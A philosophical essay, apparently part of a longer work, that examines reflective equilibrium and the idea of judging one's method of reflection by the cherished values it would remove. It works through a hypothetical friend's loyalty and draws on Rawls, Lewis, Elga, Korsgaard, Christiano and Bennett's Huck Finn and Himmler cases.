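Føllesdal gives an example of reflection that leaves this step out. He distinguishes a *total* reflective equilibrium, of all a person's moral judgments, from a *limited* one, of those in a single area. Ernst Tugendhat had complained that Rawls never justified the procedures of moral argument he relied on. Føllesdal replies that Rawls wanted a limited equilibrium about social justice, and that justifying every assumption behind the method was outside its scope. This is a fair defence of Rawls, but it means people can do ordinary reflective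 equilibrium well without examining the method. They would have to examine it to reach a more complete equilibrium, and Føllesdal doesn't claim anyone has brought all their judgments into equilibrium.

The usual definition of reflective equilibrium also takes the need for principles for granted. Someone who decides that ethics should do without general principles therefore can't reach equilibrium, however well their judgments fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why principles should be protected when everything else is open to revision. It also notes that the index of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* defines reflective equilibrium as agreement among judgments at all levels of generality, without mentioning principles. Anna might reasonably wonder whether she needs a principle of friendship at all, but she is unlikely to think of this while she is looking for the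 simplest one.

### Fixed and open-ended processes

The separate step matters more for some processes than for others. Knight describes DePaul's contrast between two versions of reflective equilibrium. In the *conservative* version, a person revises judgments only to remove incoherence, and the strength of their initial commitments determines each revision. Once we know the initial judgments, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. In the *radical* version, initial commitments don't determine the revisions in this way, and people may also learn from experiences other than philosophical argument. Knight suggests that a white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women to make up for the limits of his own experience.

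If Anna reflects in the radical way, meta-reflective equilibrium adds very little. She has no fixed routine to defend, so when she sees what her filter would do to her friendship, she reconsiders the filter just as she would a principle. The phrase then describes one thing people do within wide reflective equilibrium, though they can easily forget to do it.

The difference is much sharper if the result of Anna's routine, with its present filter and weights, defines what is valuable for her. She may come across questions about the filter while following the routine, but she has to answer them by the routine's rules, which exclude her opinions about Tom from the start. To argue that her loyalty to him bears on whether this is the right routine, she has to assess the routine without using its rules to decide which of her opinions count.

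This is a problem for anyone who thinks that wide reflective equilibrium both defines what is valuable and already includes every possible criticism of itself. To define what is valuable for Anna, a process has to be specific enough to have a result that she hasn't reached yet. The conservative version might be, since her starting judgments and the rules determine the result. But we can then ask separately whether those are the right rules. The radical version leaves the rules open, so it may have no single result. Anna's conclusions could depend on which films she happened to see. McPherson similarly doubts that there is any one set of principles he would accept in wide reflective equilibrium, because the order in which he met the arguments could change the outcome.

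The table compares four positions on a case in which process X would remove cherished value Y.

| Position | What stays fixed | What the person may revise | If X would remove Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reflective equilibrium | The method, and most of the initial judgments | Principles, and a few judgments that fit them badly | Y normally survives, and the person looks for principles that fit it |
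| Wide reflective equilibrium | In theory, very little; in practice, the weights and rules in use | Judgments, principles, background theories and opinions about method | Y competes with everything else the person thinks, and may lose |
| Meta-reflective equilibrium | Neither X nor Y | The authority of X, and the person's commitment to Y | The loss is a reason against X, which the person weighs against the reasons for X |
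| Infallible procedural authority | X | Everything else, including beliefs about where X leads | The person should give up Y, if they have followed X correctly |

### Whether the method is empty

Several critics think that wide reflective equilibrium is so accommodating that it gives no guidance. Peter Singer's dispute with its defenders shows why. People react differently to pushing a man off a footbridge and to diverting a trolley. Singer attributes this to the fact that our ancestors could kill each other at close quarters throughout our evolution, while nobody could divert a trolley until a century or two ago. He finds no moral significance in that history, and concludes that reflective equilibrium relies too heavily on such reactions. Defenders reply that anyone convinced by this can exclude those reactions from their considered judgments, or admit them and revise them later. The Stanford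 Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Singer's verdict that a method this flexible is "close to vacuous", and Raz's view that it returns us to the usual arguments about methods and theories and so is "not a method in moral philosophy at all".

McPherson makes the complaint more exact. He thinks a theory of method in ethics should help resolve the main disputes about method, such as whether general principles should take priority over judgments about cases. These disputes affect what people end up believing. For example, standard forms of consequentialism, which assess acts by their consequences, are much easier to defend if general principles take priority.

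McPherson illustrates the problem with an argument by Joshua Greene. Greene used psychological research to argue that characteristically deontological judgments, such as the judgment that an act is wrong even though it would have the best consequences, are after-the-fact rationalizations. McPherson thinks the argument is unsound but reasonable, and wide reflective equilibrium requires people to consider every reasonable argument. Someone who accepts Greene's argument will exclude those judgments from their reflection, while someone who rejects it will keep them. Both can claim to be following the method, so the method has not settled their dispute.

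Scanlon thinks the charge is largely correct, but he points out that reflective equilibrium is incompatible with two views. One is that some class of judgments or principles is justified on another basis before reflection begins. The other is that people should leave some class of considered judgments out of the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some critics defend methods that conflict with reflective equilibrium, such as Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy.

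Anna's routine also conflicts with Scanlon's account, because her filter removes even opinions that she formed calmly and that cost her money. Scanlon could object without asking what the filter would do to her friendship. McPherson criticises even Rawls's milder rule against judgments about cases in which the person stands to gain as "an ossified rule of thumb". So ordinary arguments about method might have been enough to make Anna reconsider her filter. But if she had admitted all her opinions and given simplicity a great deal of weight, Scanlon's two exclusions would not have helped her, because they do not determine how much simplicity should count.

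The charge of emptiness looks worse for meta-reflective equilibrium. The practice has no rule for how much a loss should count, so Anna can keep her routine and say that her reasons for it outweighed the loss, or abandon it and say that they didn't. McPherson imagines a man called Joe who responds to conflicts among his judgments about capital punishment by forming an unrelated belief about the moral value of art, and who thinks on reflection that this is reasonable. McPherson argues that reflective equilibrium can't rule this out, because it allows whatever adjustments a person confidently endorses. Joe might treat processes of reflection the same way. On learning that one process would end one of his friendships, he might switch to another that would end the same friendship but started from his opinions about art. We could object that the switch did nothing about the cause of the loss,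 but we would need a standard for good revisions to support that objection.

Meta-reflective equilibrium therefore settles disputes about method no better than wide reflective equilibrium does, and probably worse. But a practice can have content without settling disputes. A court that allows jurors to hear a certain kind of testimony doesn't tell them what verdict to reach, but it makes a decision that another court might reject. Similarly, someone who practises meta-reflective equilibrium counts the loss of a cherished value as a reason against a process, while anyone who treats the process as infallible has to exclude that reason. The charge is most serious against someone who offers meta-reflective equilibrium as a complete method for choosing how to reflect, which the essay that introduced the phrase does not do.

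### Practical equilibrium

Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, offers another way to protect an intuition from a theory that contradicts it. He thinks it is too strict to require that an acceptable moral theory ultimately be consistent with the intuitions a person keeps after reflection. In *practical equilibrium*, a theory can be in harmony with an intuition either by entailing it, as in ordinary reflective equilibrium, or by *approving* of it, which means that according to the theory it is morally good for the person to have the intuition.

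Eggleston's main example is act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if it produces at least as much well-being as any alternative. The theory implies that it could sometimes be right to punish an innocent person, which most people find unacceptable. In reflective equilibrium, this conflict counts against the theory. But if people came to believe that such punishment was sometimes justified, they would fear for themselves and their families, and officials would sometimes punish innocent people in the mistaken belief that it would do more good than harm. So utilitarianism probably implies that it is good for people to think punishing the innocent is never justified, even though it also implies that they are wrong. In practical equilibrium, the theory is therefore in harmony with the intuition. This alone doesn't make the theory acceptable, because a person still needs other reasons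 to find it convincing.

The same could happen with a non-utilitarian theory. One of Frances Kamm's principles about when harming people is permissible is more than 300 words long. Eggleston imagines a philosopher, Sam, who accepts Kamm's principles but adds a duty to cultivate whatever intuitions will minimise one's own wrongdoing. People would often misapply such a long principle in everyday life, so under Sam's theory they should cultivate simpler intuitions that contradict Kamm's principles.

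Practical equilibrium could let Anna avoid her conflict. Suppose people generally do more good when they feel special loyalty to their friends. An impartial theory might then imply that it is good for her to believe Tom has a special claim on her, even though it also implies that the belief is false. She could accept the theory and keep the belief.

Anna would be contradicting herself, but Eggleston replies that the inconsistency was there before she applied his test, and that she can be open about holding both views. R. M. Hare's theory also separates the principles people accept from the intuitions they live by, and Bernard Williams objected that such a combination is "not stable under reflection". Eggleston accepts that people tend to remove inconsistencies they notice, but he thinks that if both views survive, the person can still affirm the theory. He doesn't say which view Anna should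 act on when Tom and a stranger both need her on the same Sunday. That is a moral question, and he thinks people who use practical equilibrium could reasonably answer it differently.

Eggleston changes the test that a moral theory has to pass, so he offers Anna a different reflective process, practical equilibrium. She still has to decide whether to adopt it, and she can judge it by what it would do to her loyalty. It would let her keep believing that Tom has a claim on her, but only because the belief is useful, and the theory she accepted would imply that it is untrue. If she cares whether Tom really has a claim on her, she has a reason to doubt practical equilibrium, and if she took that reason into account, she would be practising meta-reflective equilibrium. A defender of Eggleston's view could reply that Tom would still get his visits.

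## Whether the criticism is circular or endless

Anna can reject the result of her routine, as Carlsmith's friend could reject Voldemort's values. But a critic may doubt that she is justified in calling the routine bad. If nothing outside her attitudes determines what is valuable for her, it is unclear what she could be wrong about. If she argues from her loyalty to Tom, she relies on one of the opinions she set up the routine to examine. And if the routine needs checking, then presumably so does whatever she uses to check it.

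### Mistakes without an independent standard

Many mistakes about processes are ordinary factual mistakes, which an idealizing subjectivist can easily recognise. Anna endorsed her routine because she thought it only protected her from prejudice and self-dealing, but it also discarded most of what she knew about Tom. Her error is like Alfred's about his puppy, and we can point it out without knowing the true worth of friendship.

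But better information would not remove every worry, as Carlsmith's example of the moral parliament showed. If Anna knows all the facts about her routine, a mistake would have to be something other than a factual error, such as an endorsement of the routine that fits poorly with the rest of what she cares about.

A novelist might plan for a woman to betray her brother in chapter 20, write nineteen chapters about someone who would never do it, and then decide that the plan was wrong. The woman doesn't exist apart from what the novelist has written and wants to write. Yet the novelist's verdict makes sense, because the plan clashes with chapters that she isn't willing to give up. Anna can mean something similar when she calls the routine wrong for her.

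The novelist could also keep the betrayal and rewrite the earlier chapters. If she would be equally happy with either book, nothing determines whether the plan or the chapters are the mistake. Likewise, if Anna's attitudes supported the routine and her loyalty equally, she could say that they clash but not which is wrong. A subjectivist has to accept that some conflicts have no answer until the person takes a side.

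Someone who wants a firmer standard could hold that there are right and wrong ways to reflect, even though there are no facts about what everyone should value. The computer engineer Wei Dai includes a similar view among the positions he finds plausible. On this view, there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into definite preferences. Someone who ignored those facts might still reach a stable equilibrium, but Dai thinks it would make sense to say that they had reflected wrongly and ended up with the wrong values, or at least the wrong values for them.

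If there are no facts about which values are right, the person's *method* could clearly still be wrong on this view, but it is harder to see how their values could be. One answer is that a fault in the method carries over to the result. If a gambler marks the cards, his winnings are unfair, even though no independent standard determines how much each player should win. Another is that there are facts about what each individual should value, but not about what everyone should value. A person's reflection might then lead them close to the values that are right for them, with a few quirks introduced by the process.

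The second answer gives Anna something for her routine to get right, but it abandons idealizing subjectivism, because her values after reflection would no longer be what makes things valuable for her. The first answer needs a standard only for methods, but its defender still has to explain what makes a method right if nobody's attitudes do. Carlsmith looked for a privileged procedure of this kind and did not find one.

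Anna may have no idea which of these views is correct. Carlsmith used to think this hardly mattered in practice, because people should reflect in every case. If careful reflection tracks independent truths about value, it will help people find them. If there are such truths but reflection can't reach them, people have no better way to look. If there are none, reflection settles the question anyway. He has since become more sceptical, partly because he doubts that "your own way of reflecting" refers to one well-defined procedure. His earlier advice would not help Anna, who wants to know which way of reflecting to use.

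### Relying on values that are under review

Anna's criticism of the routine could be called circular because she adopted the routine to decide which of her opinions she should keep, and her loyalty is one of them. When she uses her loyalty to argue against the routine, she is like a club member who votes to dissolve the committee investigating him.

The comparison assumes that the committee already has authority. Anna trusts her routine because she dislikes self-dealing, enjoys simple rules and is glad to have lost her prejudice about foreigners. No process had approved these attitudes before she relied on them. If she may use an attitude only after a process has approved it, she may not use these, and so she could never choose a process.

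A similar question arises for Rawls's method. In *Why Reflective Equilibrium?*, Eng (2014) asks whether people can use reflective equilibrium to justify choosing it. Eng thinks a method is worth little if its defender simply postulates it. Any justification for the method must either survive being applied to itself or belong to a broader position that does, and Eng questions whether *A Theory of Justice* can meet this demand. By that standard, defending Anna's routine without ever examining it would be worse than defending it with a circular argument.

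Some circles are clearly vicious, however. In a 2008 defence of using one's own mind to judge itself, Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. The first says that everything on the sheet is true, and the second says that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Someone who accepted the second sentence because of the first would have no reason to think that the paper had any connection with helium. Yudkowsky contrasts this with using one's reasoning to examine itself. People have nothing else to examine it with, and even someone who decided to trust a computer program instead would have to use their own mind to decide that.

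People can find fault with their own values or methods through such an examination. Yudkowsky points out that people who lose their religious faith notice problems while they still believe, rather than first emptying their minds and starting again. They notice that their prayers go unanswered, or that a story about divine punishment seems unjust by standards their religion taught them. Anna can similarly discover a fault in her routine, or in her loyalty, while she still has both.

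So she can use her loyalty as a consideration while its standing is in doubt, but she can't conclude that it is sound just because the routine that threatens it looks bad to someone who is loyal. Anyone who holds a value firmly will dislike a process that removes it, whatever the value is. Her dislike of the routine's result gives her a reason to look for a fault in the routine, and the case against it is stronger if she finds one she can describe without mentioning how much she wants to keep Tom. She found such a fault in the filter, which discards what people learn about each other over many years.

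Yudkowsky's defence also relies on a kind of reason for self-trust that idealizing subjectivists lack. He imagines creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep a rule that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before, which by their own standards is an excellent reason to keep it. Yudkowsky thinks we have grounds to trust ourselves more than these creatures, because natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that learned so badly.

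Natural selection could favour brains that predict the world well, but it is much harder to argue that it favoured brains that value the right things. A creature that cared only about its relatives and its own status might leave plenty of descendants. A moral realist who trusts human values would therefore need a different explanation of how people came to have accurate values. A subjectivist doesn't need that explanation, but can't appeal to a record of past success either, because on that view there are no independent results to compare the values with.

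### What self-approval is worth

A mind that approves of itself after examining itself carefully seems better off than one that doesn't. David Hume proposed a test along these lines in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He traced moral feelings to sympathy with the people whom an action or a character trait helps or harms. He thought that people who understand this origin will approve of it, and that their moral feelings will grow stronger. But he argued that the understanding undermines itself when it follows only its own most general principles, and leaves no grounds for any belief.

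Christine Korsgaard brings these passages together in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). On her reading of Hume, a part of our nature has authority if we can still endorse it when we apply it to its own workings. She also finds in Hume a second test, in which we compare different parts of our nature, for example by asking whether self-interest gives us reason to welcome our moral feelings. Anna's test resembles this second test, since she judges her way of reflecting by her other concerns.

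Korsgaard thinks that approving of a character trait in general is not enough. She imagines a lawyer who discovers that a rich client made a later, valid will, which leaves to a worthless nephew the money that the earlier will left to medical research. The lawyer could easily suppress the later will. Even if he approves of his own honesty and understands why honest people do good on the whole, he can still ask why he should act honestly *now*, when it would do no good. Korsgaard concludes, following Kant, that reflection has to test each motive as it comes up.

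Anna's endorsement of her routine is general in the same way. She approved of it as a habit, largely because of how it changed her opinions about foreigners, and she can still ask whether she should follow it in Tom's case. But Korsgaard's point applies equally to her loyalty. Even if she were glad to be a loyal person, that would not show that she should lend Tom money this month instead of giving it to someone who needs it more.

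Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) gives a more exact account of what self-approval can and cannot show. An inductive method is a rule for how strongly to believe a hypothesis on given evidence. People can use such a rule to estimate anything, including the accuracy of inductive methods and of the rule itself. In Lewis's terms, a method *recommends* another if, by the first method's estimates, no rival is more accurate than the second. A method is *immodest* if it recommends itself.

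Immodesty is easy to achieve. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". But if somebody trusts a method and, by its own estimates, a rival is more accurate, they ought to switch to the rival. Lewis therefore treats immodesty as necessary for stable trust in a method, but not as enough to earn that trust.

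He then tried the requirement on a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn that contains only red and white ones. Each method in the family adds an imaginary sample of λ balls, half of each colour, to the real balls drawn so far:

probability that the next ball is red = (red balls drawn + λ/2) ÷ (balls drawn + λ)

After a single draw, which produces a red ball, the method with λ = 2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the next ball will be red, and the method with λ = 0 gives a probability of 1. Lewis proved that, on Carnap's measure of accuracy, exactly one method in the family is immodest for any given sample, meaning that it is the most accurate by its own estimates. When every ball so far has been the same colour, that is the method with λ = 0, so someone using the only immodest method would be certain about the second ball after seeing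 the first.

Lewis found this plainly unreasonable. He kept the requirement of immodesty and looked for the fault in either the choice of candidates or the measure of accuracy. He preferred to blame the measure, and thought that avoiding the bad result was itself "a rather good reason" for rejecting that measure. So he let an unacceptable result count against one part of the procedure that produced it, just as Anna does with her filter. But Lewis was judging methods for predicting facts, such as the colour of a ball, and an idealizing subjectivist has no such facts to predict.

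How much the requirement excludes also depends on details that look minor. If estimates of accuracy ignore every circumstance the evidence has ruled out, each of Carnap's methods recommends itself, so the requirement doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### Recommending a replacement

If a method must recommend itself to deserve stable trust, then a method that recommends doubting it may seem incoherent. In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, Elga (2010) imagines a reader who complains that a consumer magazine always ranks itself first among consumer magazines. Elga thinks the editors can fairly answer that when they recommend a toaster, they present that recommendation as a good one, so they can't consistently say that a magazine with the opposite advice is better.

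Littlejohn's *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?* (2019) quotes an example from Elga. One magazine recommends buying only toaster X, but also recommends following a second magazine, which recommends buying only toaster Y. A reader can't follow both pieces of advice. Elga concludes that no inductive method can coherently recommend a competitor over itself.

Anna avoids this problem because she isn't following her routine when she turns against it. She is weighing it against her loyalty, her other concerns and what she knows about how people come to understand their friends. Likewise, a reader can cancel a subscription for her own reasons, whether or not the editors are consistent. Elga's argument would apply if the routine were Anna's only way of judging anything, and following it led her both to reject Tom's claim and to rely on another method that supported the claim.

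Meta-reflective equilibrium is more vulnerable to this problem, at least if Anna treats it as her most basic way of deciding how to reflect. Suppose she comes to believe that weighing every process against what she would lose by it is making her calculating, and that she cherishes not being calculating about her friends. By the practice's own standards, this loss is a reason to doubt it. If she concluded from this that she should stop counting such losses, the practice would require her both to count them and to stop counting them.

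Elga faced a similar difficulty in debates about disagreement. On a *conciliatory* view, someone who learns that an equally well-placed person disagrees with them should move towards that person's opinion. But people also disagree about the conciliatory view, so anyone who held it would have to move away from it. Elga's solution is to be conciliatory about many subjects, but not about how to respond to disagreement. Anna could likewise exempt meta-reflective equilibrium from its own test, but she would then be protecting one procedure from criticism after refusing to protect her routine.

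Littlejohn doubts that an exemption is needed. If a conciliatory view requires someone to suspend judgment on that view itself, they can do so and still revise their opinions when people disagree with them about other things. Unlike buying only X and only Y, doubting a practice while continuing it is possible. The jurist John Austin once suggested that lovers can benefit society by kissing without thinking of the common good. On this approach, Anna could keep weighing processes against her cherished values while unsure whether doing so is wise.

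Elga anticipated this answer. He argues that someone who moves towards a rival view of disagreement should also change how they handle later disagreements. Littlejohn replies that this argument assumes a principle connecting people's opinions about methods with the methods they use, and that the principle can be read in more than one way. It might require people to change their method when their opinion changes, or it might only require that the two match, which people could also achieve by keeping their old opinion.

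Littlejohn's answer seems adequate while Anna only has doubts. It becomes awkward if she grows convinced that the practice is damaging her friendships, because continuing would then mean doing what she firmly believes she shouldn't. But she could also limit the practice. She might examine a way of reflecting when she first adopts it or when it leads to something alarming, but not when she is with Tom.

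### Who checks the check

To judge her routine, Anna has to decide how much her loyalty matters compared with her wish to avoid favouritism. She might get this wrong. To find out, she would need a further test, which she might also get wrong.

Carlsmith describes how quickly the levels multiply. He imagines being told that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, without taking any step of reasoning that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. He wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of supervision. It feels to him like a contest to name the largest number. He pictures an army of ethereal copies of himself who can't move until all their supervisors arrive, which never happens because more can always be added.

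Carlsmith accepts that people have limited time, can't be certain their reasoning is right, and may easily find a process they trust more than their present opinions, and none of this troubles him. The regress arises because the output of the process is supposed to *constitute* what is valuable for him. If a more thorough process could correct that output, the original process wasn't fully idealized.

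Anna needs less than this if she only wants to decide how far to trust her routine. Her second-level test can improve on what she would otherwise have done, even if a third test would improve on it again. Similarly, a house buyer can learn a lot from a surveyor without hiring a second one to check the first. The regress is therefore a bigger problem for a theory that uses meta-reflective equilibrium to define value than for a person who uses it to look for faults.

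Hume argued in the *Treatise* that checking does harm if it never ends. Every judgment, he said, needs correcting by a second judgment about how reliable we are, which needs correcting by a third. He thought each correction adds a new doubt, so our original confidence should shrink to nothing. In his view, we escape this only because our minds can't keep up such strained reasoning for long.

But further doubts don't always lower a person's confidence. Suppose Anna thinks she judges such conflicts correctly 90 per cent of the time, then realises she isn't sure of the figure. If the true figure is as likely to be 95 as 85, the average is still 90. A third test may leave her conclusion unchanged or even support it.

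She still has to stop somewhere, and one sensible place is where she has no particular reason for doubt. She began to question the routine because she saw what it would do to her friendship, and she could require an equally definite reason before questioning her second test. Remembering that she had carried it out on the evening after Tom did her a favour would be a reason to repeat it, but the mere possibility of a mistake would not. Frankfurt's comparison with stopping work on a sum supports her. However, something may have removed her doubts without answering them. For example, someone may emerge from Carlsmith's bliss machine with no doubts about the value of bliss.

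Anna could also stop when further checks no longer change the result. Suppose she rates the strength of Tom's claim on a scale from 0 to 100, and starts at 50. Her first check raises the rating by 10, her second lowers it by 5, her third raises it by 2.5, and so on, with each change half the size of the last and in the opposite direction. The rating settles near 57, and after a few checks she can see roughly where it will end up. But if each check simply reversed the last one, the rating would swing between 50 and 60 forever. She would learn from more checking only that her attitudes don't determine a more exact rating than that range.

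Carlsmith hopes that different ways of reflecting will converge to a limited extent. Even if his possible idealized selves disagree about a great deal, few of them are likely to want to eat as many bricks as they can. Similarly, a group that can't agree on a voting rule may still unanimously reject one that would be terrible for everyone. Such partial agreement can identify some mistakes without identifying a single correct process.

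Agreement isn't always reassuring, though. Carlsmith also imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever order they learn things in and however hard they try to avoid it. The versions would then all agree, but he suspects that they might all be wrong in some sense that an idealizing subjectivist would struggle to explain.

Anna will often stop because she runs out of time. Tom is expecting her on Sunday, and she can't postpone the visit until she has settled every question about how to reflect. It makes sense to spend longer on decisions that are hard to reverse, such as ending the friendship, than on a single visit. Running out of time excuses her for stopping but doesn't show that she stopped in the right place, so she has reason to return to the question later. If she has all the time she wants and her attitudes still don't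 settle the question, she may simply have to decide which process to stand by.

### Three kinds of approval

The regress might end with a process that the person approves of, but they could give their approval at different times and based on different values. Let *v* be a person's present values and *X(v)* the values that process X would produce from them. A set of values approves a process if someone who held those values and understood the process would approve of it.

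- *Approval afterwards*: X(v) approves X.
- *Informed approval beforehand*: v approves X, knowing what X(v) would be.
- *Stepwise approval*: X consists of several stages, and the values at each stage approve the move to the next.

A process is self-ratifying if the people it has changed approve of it afterwards, and brainwashing can pass this test. People brainwashed into caring only about paperclips will judge the brainwashing by its effect on the number of paperclips. They will approve of it, because it gave the world one more person who makes paperclips. The same reasoning applies to eating bricks, collecting helium, and almost any other set of values, so for each there could be a process that produces those values and passes the test.

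Requiring approval afterwards does exclude a few processes. A sect might lie to people to recruit them, then teach them to hate lying above everything else. If the teaching works and the recruits find out how the sect won them over, they will condemn the process that gave them their values, though they may still be glad to have become honest. Failing the test shows that the process conflicts with the values it produced, but not whether the person should change those values, keep them, or find a better route to them.

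Informed approval beforehand is much harder for a brainwasher to get. Hardly anyone who cares about their children would agree to a treatment if they knew that afterward they would care only about paperclips. Anna's routine doesn't clearly have this kind of approval either. She didn't know about X(v) when she endorsed the routine, and once she did, her attitudes were divided.

A process could be bad even if people gave it informed approval beforehand, because people can knowingly approve of harmful things. Some might gladly agree to look at Carlsmith's whirling pixels, for example. The test can also be impossible to apply, because a person may not be able to understand X(v), just as Carlsmith could not understand what his galaxy-sized self wanted.

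If approval beforehand were strictly necessary, people would also be stuck with some of their worst attitudes. Suppose a man despises his new neighbours and learns that spending a few evenings with them would end his contempt. He may refuse to go because he despises them. In meta-reflective equilibrium, his disapproval gives him a reason against going but doesn't settle the question. He may also value fairness, or dislike holding opinions about people he has never talked to, and these attitudes belong to v as much as his contempt does.

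### Small approved steps

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested a way to rely on improved versions of oneself without accepting just any self-ratifying process. He proposes taking "baby steps", each of which ratifies the next. Anna might first get some rest and deal with whatever is worrying her most, rather than try to describe her fully idealized self. The calmer Anna would then decide what to do next, perhaps spend a month talking to people who disagree with her about friendship, and after that she would choose the following step.

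Stepwise approval blocks crude brainwashing, because nobody at the first stage would agree to it. It also takes less imagination than informed approval of the whole process. Anna never has to understand a very different version of herself, since each version only has to understand the next.

Christiano offers this as a heuristic, not a definition of what is good. He thinks it is most useful when people are badly placed to work out directly what is good, for instance because they are busy fending off catastrophe or fighting one another. He expects the simple version to lose much of its value after a few steps have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, leaving people with hard questions about which further improvements are best. Carlsmith finds this a reasonable version of idealization to defer to.

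Christiano also warns that even the simplest steps involve value judgments. How the process begins may affect how a person ends up balancing conflicting desires. He thinks this is easier to see in groups, where an early reform can change who holds power and so affect every later decision.

Stepwise approval has a further weakness, which is that a series of small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose a value begins with a weight of 100 and loses a fifth of its remaining weight at each step. After successive steps its weight is 80, 64, 51, 41, 33, 26, 21, 17, 13 and 11. The calculation for ten steps is:

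0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

The value keeps about 11 per cent of its original weight, even though no step removed more than a fifth of what remained. Later losses are also easier to approve. The first step removes 20 points and the tenth fewer than 3, and the person who approves the tenth already cares much less about the value than the person who approved the first.

Taking smaller steps doesn't solve the problem if the person takes more of them. A value that loses 2 per cent of its weight at each step keeps 82 per cent after ten steps, but only 13 per cent after a hundred.

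The table shows how four processes do on the three tests. The answers assume people with fairly ordinary values at the start.

| Process | Approval afterwards | Informed approval beforehand | Stepwise approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred learns that his puppy is a robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A single treatment makes someone care only about paperclips | Yes | No | No |
| A sect uses lies to make recruits hate lying | No | Probably not | Not if the recruits know about the lies |
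| Ten steps each remove a fifth of a cherished value | Probably | Probably not | Yes |

A person can therefore approve every step and still reject the overall change. To guard against this, she can compare each stage with the starting point as well as with the stage before. Anna could resolve to stop and review whenever a step would take a cherished value below half its original weight. If the value lost a fifth of its weight at each step, she would stop before the fourth, which would reduce it from 51 to 41 percent of the original. She could also write down now what she thinks she owes Tom and why, so that she could later read her reasons and not have only a vague memory of having felt differently.

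These precautions require every review to take the original values into account, which may not always be justified. A woman who at eight cared most about being the fastest runner in her street has probably lost nearly all of that ambition by forty, through changes too gradual to notice, and nobody thinks this needs correcting. Her case can't be distinguished from a slow corruption by the percentages alone. If Anna found that ten revisions had reduced Tom's claim to a ninth of its former strength, she would have to re-examine them to see whether she had learned something at each step or had merely got used to the previous loss.

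## Telling a cherished value from a prejudice

Anna's precautions would work just as well for a bigot. Suppose Conrad comes from an old landowning family and is proud that nobody in it has ever married a labourer. He makes decisions by asking how they would look to the people on the other side, and this habit has made him a fair magistrate. Now his daughter wants to marry a farmhand's son. Conrad sees that if he thought about the match in his usual way, he would lose his pride of rank and his contempt for the families in the village. If Anna may count the loss of her loyalty against her routine, it seems Conrad may count the loss of his pride against his habit.

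A critic could therefore object that meta-reflective equilibrium protects whatever a person happens to love, and so blocks moral improvement. In steps:

1. If a person cherishes a value, the prospect of losing it is a reason for them to doubt a process that would remove it.
2. Some people cherish their prejudices.
3. So those people have a reason to doubt any process that would remove their prejudices.
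4. Anyone who has a reason to doubt a process may refuse to follow it.
5. So those people may refuse to follow any process that would remove their prejudices.

The fourth step is false, because other reasons can outweigh a reason for doubt. Conrad loves his daughter, prides himself on his fairness, and has trusted his way of thinking in court for twenty years. Cherishing his rank gives it some weight against these reasons, but they can still outweigh it.

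The third step still stands, and many people will find it hard to accept because they think contempt for labourers should have no weight. We could restrict the first step to values that deserve to be cherished, but Conrad would then have to know which values those are before he could start, and he is sure that his pride is one of them. We could instead give cherished values no weight, but that would also remove one of the ways people escape a bad morality.

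### Huck Finn and Himmler

Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) examines what happens when a bad morality conflicts with sympathy. He uses *sympathy* to mean any fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone in pain or reluctance to cause someone misfortune. Because sympathy is a feeling rather than a judgment about what one ought to do, it can conflict with anyone's principles, good or bad.

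Huck, the hero of Mark Twain's novel, is a white boy from Missouri who has helped a slave called Jim to run away. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. He asks himself what Jim's owner ever did to him to deserve such mean treatment. Jim then says that he hopes to buy his wife and children out of slavery, and will arrange to steal the children if he can't. Huck is horrified, and sets off in a canoe to turn him in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says he is white. He believes he has done wrong out of weakness.

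Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Huck can argue from principles about property and about what he owes Jim's owner, but he never thinks that friendship gives Jim a claim on him, or that nobody can own a person. He has only a feeling against doing it, and Rawls's filters would probably have excluded any judgment he based on that feeling, since he was upset and hesitant. Unlike Anna, who can explain what is wrong with her filter, Huck can't explain what is wrong with his morality. But he would have made a terrible mistake if he had ignored his reluctance for that reason.

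Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps, also felt a conflict between sympathy and principle, according to Bennett. In a speech to S.S. generals, he praised men who had seen hundreds of corpses lying side by side and "remained decent fellows". He wanted his men to keep their sympathies and carry out the killings anyway. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a division in his mind. He had reasons to exaggerate his suffering, so we can't be sure how much sympathy he felt. But his speeches show that he regarded the horror of the killings as a burden that great men have to bear, so however bad he felt, he would never have taken the feeling as a reason to doubt his principles.

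The two cases suggest that a feeling can correct a principle even when the person has no argument for the feeling, but only if they treat it as evidence against the principle. If Huck had treated his sickness as Himmler treated his nausea, he would have admired himself for betraying Jim. Himmler treated his principles as no more open to correction than an infallible process would be, and he took his nausea, the strongest evidence against them, as a sign of how hard they were to live up to.

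Bennett's third example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who believed that God justly condemns people to eternal torment. Edwards wrote that the saints in heaven will watch this torment without pity, because they will know that pity for the damned is not fitting. Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy played little part in Edwards's life. If a process brings a person's feelings into line with its principles before they assess the process, no feeling will be left to make them object. So Anna has good reason to examine her routine while she still cares about Tom.

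After saving Jim, Huck decides to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks he overlooked the option of living by principles and revising them, partly by checking them against his sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen did something like this. He began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. In one poem, he describes a man choking to death in a gas attack to show why nobody should tell children that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

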